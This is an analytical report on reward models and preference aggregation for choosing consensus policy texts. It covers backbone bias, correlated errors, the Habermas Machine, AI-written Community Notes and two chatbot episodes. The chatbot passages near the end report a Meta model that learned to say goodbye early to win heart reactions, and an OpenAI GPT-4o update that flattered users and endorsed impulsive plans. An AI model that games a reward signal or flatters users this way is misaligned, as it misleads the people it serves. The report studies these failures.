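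A systematic test used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. "Agency" words concern individual achievement, such as success and skill, and "communion" words concern relationships, such as love and friends. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma group, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama group. For questions about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The same difference between the groups appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained networks gave these words before any training on preferences.

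The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same data and settings for both. In a run on 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Across runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the gap was smaller with more data, and countering it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than those built on Gemma, and 100,000 comparisons did not close their gap with either the Llama or the Gemma models. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's training method deliberately preserved part of the original network, which may also have preserved the bias.

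The residents' 10,000 pooled answers are fewer than the comparisons in the smallest of these runs, so if all the residents' models start from one backbone, they may share its initial lean and keep most of it. On Llama, they might all overrate a draft about drivers' freedom of choice, and on Gemma one about neighbourliness. A lean is not an error if the residents share it, but two backbones that lean in different directions can't both be right about the same residents. Assigning half the residents to each backbone would offset the leans only to the extent that one overrates what the other underrates.

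These experiments tested mainly one-word answers, two groups of values and, in the controlled runs, models of 2 and 3 billion parameters. Using larger models may not solve the problem, because in a separate comparison of the underlying Llama and Gemma networks, the difference between "Freedom" and "Love" mostly grew with network size. Earlier work had found the same qualitative pattern in high-scoring answers of several words. But none of these studies measured how much a bias in scoring single words changes the ranking of whole policy drafts.

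### Responses on which people disagree

A backbone's bias matters most where people's values differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested preference models in such cases, using 50 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as writing a motto or a short blurb. For every request, 25 people rated each of 15 responses. A second set of judgements, also from 25 people, compared responses in pairs. The researchers then checked how well the scores of six reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models tracked the average human rating.

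The reward models' scores tracked human ratings less well on the responses that divided raters most, and also where responses were of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because developers train these models mostly on clear-cut cases. Some of the drop would happen anyway. If a model's scores correlate at 0.6 with human ratings, they will correlate at only about 0.35 on a subset whose ratings vary half as much, even if the model's errors are no larger. The comparison is also with the average rater, and a pooled model can at best match that average. The results are a reason to want per-person models for divisive drafts, and they suggest that reward models are a poor starting point there. They do not estimate shared error, because the comparison does not measure whether the reward models err in the same direction.

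The paper is better known for another finding, that different language models write strikingly similar responses. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined that finding in September 2026, using new responses and some of the original ones. They contest three points:

- **The leading example.** Jiang and colleagues had described 25 models' metaphors for time as forming two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". (One version of the paper speaks more cautiously of two visible regions in a plot.) Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. In the original responses they obtained, 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving.
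- **The baseline.** The original paper compared responses to one prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Responses to the same prompt that express different ideas are already very similar by the paper's measure, and 20% to 32% of such pairs pass its threshold for convergence.
- **The remedy.** The original paper called for changes to how developers train models. Schaeffer and colleagues found no evidence for that conclusion and showed that rewording the prompt raised the measured diversity.

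Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that responses concentrate on one idea. Some convergence remains under their stricter baseline, where the original pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither group has a reliable set of human responses for comparison, so it is unknown whether people would be less repetitive. The main analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues does not test the result about reward models and divided raters.

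### From ordinary items to extreme ones

Nearly all these figures are averages over ordinary questions, and they may not hold where the errors are largest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested this with 15 leading models, whose right-or-wrong records correlated at 0.46 on average. All 15 models missed 16 of the 480 questions. A standard statistical model in which one hidden factor drives all the errors predicted far fewer such questions at a correlation of 0.46, and matched the observed number only at 0.88. On a second test, the average correlation was 0.38, and matching the observed number took a correlation of 0.64.

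Part of that gap may come from the conversion, because two right-or-wrong records generally correlate less strongly than the hidden tendencies behind them. Joint failures were also rare, 16 on one test and 6 on the other, so the estimates are imprecise. The gap also appeared when the researchers kept only one model from each provider. The statistical model comes from finance. Investors used it to price bundles of loans, and they too found that one correlation could not describe both ordinary losses and simultaneous defaults.

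A question that every model misses differs from a draft that a search selects because every model overrates it. Christian and colleagues came closer to the second case by scoring every possible one-word answer and examining the highest-scoring ones, which clearly showed the backbones' preferences. For whole drafts, even if the models' errors had a correlation of 0.2 on a few hundred ordinary drafts, the correlation could be much higher on the few that a search over 100,000 might select.

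## Evidence from systems tested with real people

A few research teams have built systems that resemble the city's and shown the chosen texts to real people. Their searches were shorter than those in the earlier experiments, and people usually made the final decision. The results are therefore better evidence about whether predicted approval turns into real approval under mild optimization than about what a search over 100,000 drafts would do.

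### The best of 16 statements

Bakker and colleagues built the earliest close match, a system in which a 70-billion-parameter language model drafts 16 statements from a group's written opinions. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 groups, for training and testing. In the main tests, the system returned the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, and group members rated both their agreement with it and its quality from 1 to 7.

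They rated statements from three simpler systems too. The table covers questions on which the group was divided at the start.

| System | Statements less divisive than the original proposal | Rounds with a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, best of 16 | 65.6% | 40.8% |
| Same model, no selection | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Model prompted with examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
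| Model prompted without examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |

Across all questions, groups preferred the full system's statements to those of the prompted models more than 70% of the time. Participants also preferred their favourite of the system's statements to their favourite of the other group members' opinions 65% of the time, though the members had not written those opinions to win agreement.

The first two rows are the relevant comparison for the city because the two systems differ only in the selection step. Choosing the best of 16 raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 13%, and by about 30% on topics absent from the training data. So at n = 16, real approval rose along with predicted approval. The researchers did not vary n, so their results don't show where real approval would have stopped rising.

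They also tested whether the statements reflected the particular people in the group. For some statements, they silently left out one or two members' opinions. Those members agreed with the statements 0.47 points less than the members whose opinions were used, but rated the statements' quality about the same. The statements were evidently tailored, at least partly, to the opinions the system had used. But the drafting model also read those opinions, so the tailoring may have come from it rather than from the preference model.

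### Why the welfare function made no difference

In a further experiment, Bakker and colleagues chose statements by the average, the product or the minimum of the predicted scores, then computed the same three measures from people's actual ratings. The statements chosen by each rule should have scored highest on that rule's own measure, but none did. Statements chosen by the average even had a higher minimum rating than statements chosen by the minimum, and this was the only clear difference.

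A common quality factor would explain most of this. Suppose each member's predicted score is the sum of a personal part and a part that is the same for everyone, such as how sensible and well written the statement is. If the common part varies enough between statements, all three rules will tend to pick the statement where it is highest. Selecting for predicted agreement also raised the statements' quality ratings, which fits this explanation. Bakker and colleagues raise this possibility, but add that people may call a statement good because they agree with it.

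Their own explanation for the null result is that the statements chosen by averaging already pleased the least satisfied member, so the other rules had little room to improve on them. This hardly competes with the other explanation, because a statement that is better overall also pleases the least satisfied member more.

The small size of the groups also matters. If five members' scores vary independently across statements, with the same average and spread, the group's average and minimum still correlate at 0.67. If half of the variance in each score is common to all five, the correlation is 0.91. A moderate quality factor is therefore enough to make the rules nearly interchangeable. Prediction errors could explain the result that went the wrong way, because the minimum of five scores keeps over twice as much variance from individual errors as the average does.

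A common factor therefore seems likely, but the experiment can't measure its size. A count of how often the three rules chose the same statement would help. The null result also can't be assumed to hold for a city of 1,000, where the average and the minimum can differ much more easily. The participants' ratings show that at least part of what the models' scores had in common reflected real quality, but some of it could still be shared error.

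### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, which replaces the average with a simulated election. It combines the members' predicted rankings of 16 statements by the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs and keeps near-duplicates from splitting the vote. The 1.4-billion-parameter preference model learned from people's rankings and, as a secondary task, from their quality ratings, so its training deliberately includes general quality.

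The machine repeats this procedure to produce several finalists. The members themselves rank the finalists and critique the winner. The machine then drafts revised statements, and the members rank again.

In one experiment, one member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator and earned a bonus for each of their statements that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The group saw only one statement from the machine, so the result tests the machine's own choice rather than a shortlist. In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64% to 68% of cases. Groups also became less divided, as the gap between the shares of members on either side of an issue widened by about eight percentage points. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the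 UK population.

In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues removed the system's components one at a time and report that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed.

Some of the approval for the machine's statements may have been due to their length. They averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the mediators' statements, and length affected how participants ranked and rated statements. After the researchers controlled for length, participants still endorsed the machine's statements more than the mediators'.

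Critics have mostly questioned the system's purpose. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes several of them. Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each assume a purpose for deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the Association for Computing Machinery's BLOG@CACM, calls the findings statistically sound, then raises similar questions. A brief search found no independent replication.

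In the follow-up, the developers write that it is hard to rule out errors in the preference model that subtly and systematically bias the output. They also warn that optimizing for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements with little content. One remedy they propose is to show participants the model's predictions about them so that they can correct the wrong ones.

### What a short search and a final vote prevent

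A shared error had little chance of deciding the outcome in either system, and an example shows why. Suppose one draft in 1,000 has a flaw that all the models reward so strongly that it beats every sound draft. The city could publish the winner of one search, or it could run four separate searches and let residents vote on the four winners. If residents recognize the flaw, they will choose a flawed draft only when all four winners have it.

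| Drafts in each search | Chance that a single winner is flawed | Chance that all four finalists are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1 in 16 million |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1 in 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 16% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The residents' vote is a strong defence only when the search is short enough to leave a good draft on the ballot. With 16 drafts, the flawed draft rarely turns up and the vote removes nearly all of the remaining risk, but with 10,000, residents have no sound draft to choose.

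Drawing the finalists separately, as the Habermas Machine does, is safer than taking them all from one search. If the city ran one search over 4,000 drafts and put the top four on the ballot, all four would be flawed 57% of the time, compared with 16% if it ran four searches of 1,000.

### Community Notes

On the social network X, users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X displays a note if people who normally disagree find it helpful. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to combine several users' notes into 100 candidate notes per post, then picked one with a simulated jury of raters.

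A single network predicted every juror's rating. It received 1,024 numbers describing the post and the note, but only two describing the juror: one for how readily they rate notes helpful and one for their viewpoint. Its predictions could therefore differ between jurors in even fewer ways than those of the low-rank models described earlier.

In one test, 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, preferred the chosen note to the best existing one 75.2% of the time. A second test isolated the selection step by comparing the chosen note with a random candidate. Participants preferred the chosen note 61.5% of the time, so optimizing the simulated jury's verdict over 100 candidates still improved the note for real people.

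The predicted scores were too high. The researchers only used posts for which the chosen note had a predicted score above 0.4, X's threshold for a helpful note. When they ran the participants' ratings through X's algorithm, the chosen notes averaged 0.32. A search that favours overrated notes would produce such a gap, but so might other features of the test. The participants were not the people the jury simulated, and each note had only about five ratings, while a note on X effectively needs ten to reach helpful status. The best existing notes averaged only 0.24 with the same participants.

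De and colleagues also found a source of shared error in the way the votes were counted. If each of 1,000 jurors has a 60% chance of finding a note helpful, giving each juror the most likely rating produces 1,000 helpful votes when the expected number is 600. This inflation made the simulated scores less accurate, so the researchers instead drew each juror's rating at random according to the predicted probabilities. The Habermas Machine uses each person's most likely ranking, and a city that did the same could make a mild common preference look unanimous.

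*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system, X's AI note writer, as it operated in June 2026. Two language models draft up to three notes each for a post. A scoring model picks the best note from each language model, and further models reject notes that raters would probably dislike. These filters predict the verdict of the community as a whole, not of individual raters. Human raters then vote on whether a note appears.

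Across the four main feeds of posts, the filters let a note through for 12% to 30% of the posts that had a draft. Raters found notes helpful on only 7.9% to 10.5% of those posts. Many notes never get enough ratings for a verdict, so the filters weren't necessarily wrong about the rest. Notes written by people did little better, with 10.4% rated helpful even after leaving out most of those with too few ratings. Still, a high predicted score was far from a guarantee of approval, and X would have displayed every note that passed the filters if raters hadn't voted on them.

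The votes also improve later drafts. One filter, an external anchor in daily use, compares each new note with the writer's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures, and rejects it if it repeats a recognizable mistake. Li, De and colleagues (2025) had argued for this division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, in which AI may write notes, a diverse community decides which ones to show, and the community's ratings help train the AI. Whether the raters are right matters more as a system learns more from their ratings.

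### Accurate juries without a search

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, modelled each person who had labelled a large set of online comments for toxicity. A moderator can specify a jury, for instance six men and six women with a given mix of ethnic backgrounds. The system then samples matching annotators, predicts each one's label and combines the predictions. When 18 moderators of online communities composed juries, their choices changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

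Modelling people separately improved predictions of both individual and group labels. The individual predictions differed from people's labels by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on combined labels. For the combined label of everyone who had rated a comment, the errors were 0.27 and 0.41 respectively.

The fall from 0.62 to 0.27 allows a rough check on shared error, though the paper does not make this check. If average errors shrink in the same proportion as standard deviations, and both figures describe similar comments, the combined error has about 19% of the variance of an individual error. The correlation between two annotators' errors can then be at most about 0.19, by the formula for the variance of an average. This is encouraging, but noise in people's own labels lowers the correlation, as it would for residents' separate answers.

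However, nobody had searched for comments that the simulated jury misjudged. On a live platform, people trying to get abuse past the moderators would search for such comments.

### Products that optimize users' reactions

The systems optimized most strongly for real people's preferences have been commercial chatbots. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta to predict whether a user would react to a chatbot's message with a heart. Users did so for about one message in 1,000. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts and fixed weights on helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million real prompts.

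| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in predicted hearts | – | +18% | +33% |
| Change in actual hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score, from a separate reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

The most strongly optimized chatbot sometimes said goodbye in every message, even to a user who had only typed gibberish. Both optimized versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

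In the first two rows of the table, actual hearts rose nearly as much as the model predicted, and both predictions fall within the margins of error of the live tests. The comparison is rough because the predictions came from a fixed set of prompts. Even so, the model predicted hearts fairly well, which suggests the problem was that hearts are a poor measure of what users want from a chatbot, rather than that the generator exploited a flawed model.

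In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Han and colleagues explain that people often give a heart as they end a conversation. A goodbye at that point accompanies satisfaction but doesn't cause it. A chatbot that says goodbye early reproduces this sign of satisfaction but ends a conversation that the user may have wanted to continue.

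The extra farewells were the most visible symptom, but if they had kept getting twice the usual number of hearts, they would account for only about 2 points of the 28% increase. Most of the rest probably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone, which users may really have liked.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to get hearts, the model's average score had correlated at 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to return in their second week. Neither result shows what happens when a system is trained to get hearts.

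*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published by OpenAI in May 2025, describes a similar failure. After an update that April, GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, began to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and it noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it, then began to withdraw it three days later.

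### When the reactions are wrong

Both companies had pooled the reactions of many users instead of optimizing per-person models, so these episodes are not examples of many separate models failing together. They matter to the city because part of the error was in the reactions, and no improvement in the models would remove that part.

Suppose a draft is worth 1 point to residents once they have thought about it, but its warm tone leads them to rate it 3 at first, and their models predict 4. The models' error adds one point to the overestimate, and the residents' own first reactions add the other two. Models that predicted those reactions perfectly would still score the draft at 3, and so would a new vote if residents cast it as quickly as they gave the reactions in the training data. OpenAI's trial of the update with real users was a check of this kind, and it favoured the flattering model.

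This limits the benefit of having real people vote on the finalists, because their vote protects only against errors that the models make and people don't. The Habermas Machine's participants had written out their own views, read several statements and criticised one before the final choice. That put them in a better position to judge than someone tapping a heart icon, but a statement's length still influenced them.

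Modelling each user separately would help where people's habits differ. If some users give hearts to correct facts and others to kind words, separate models can learn what each user rewards. But a habit that nearly everyone has, such as giving a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, would remain when the models' scores are added, like the hasty preference for long drafts.
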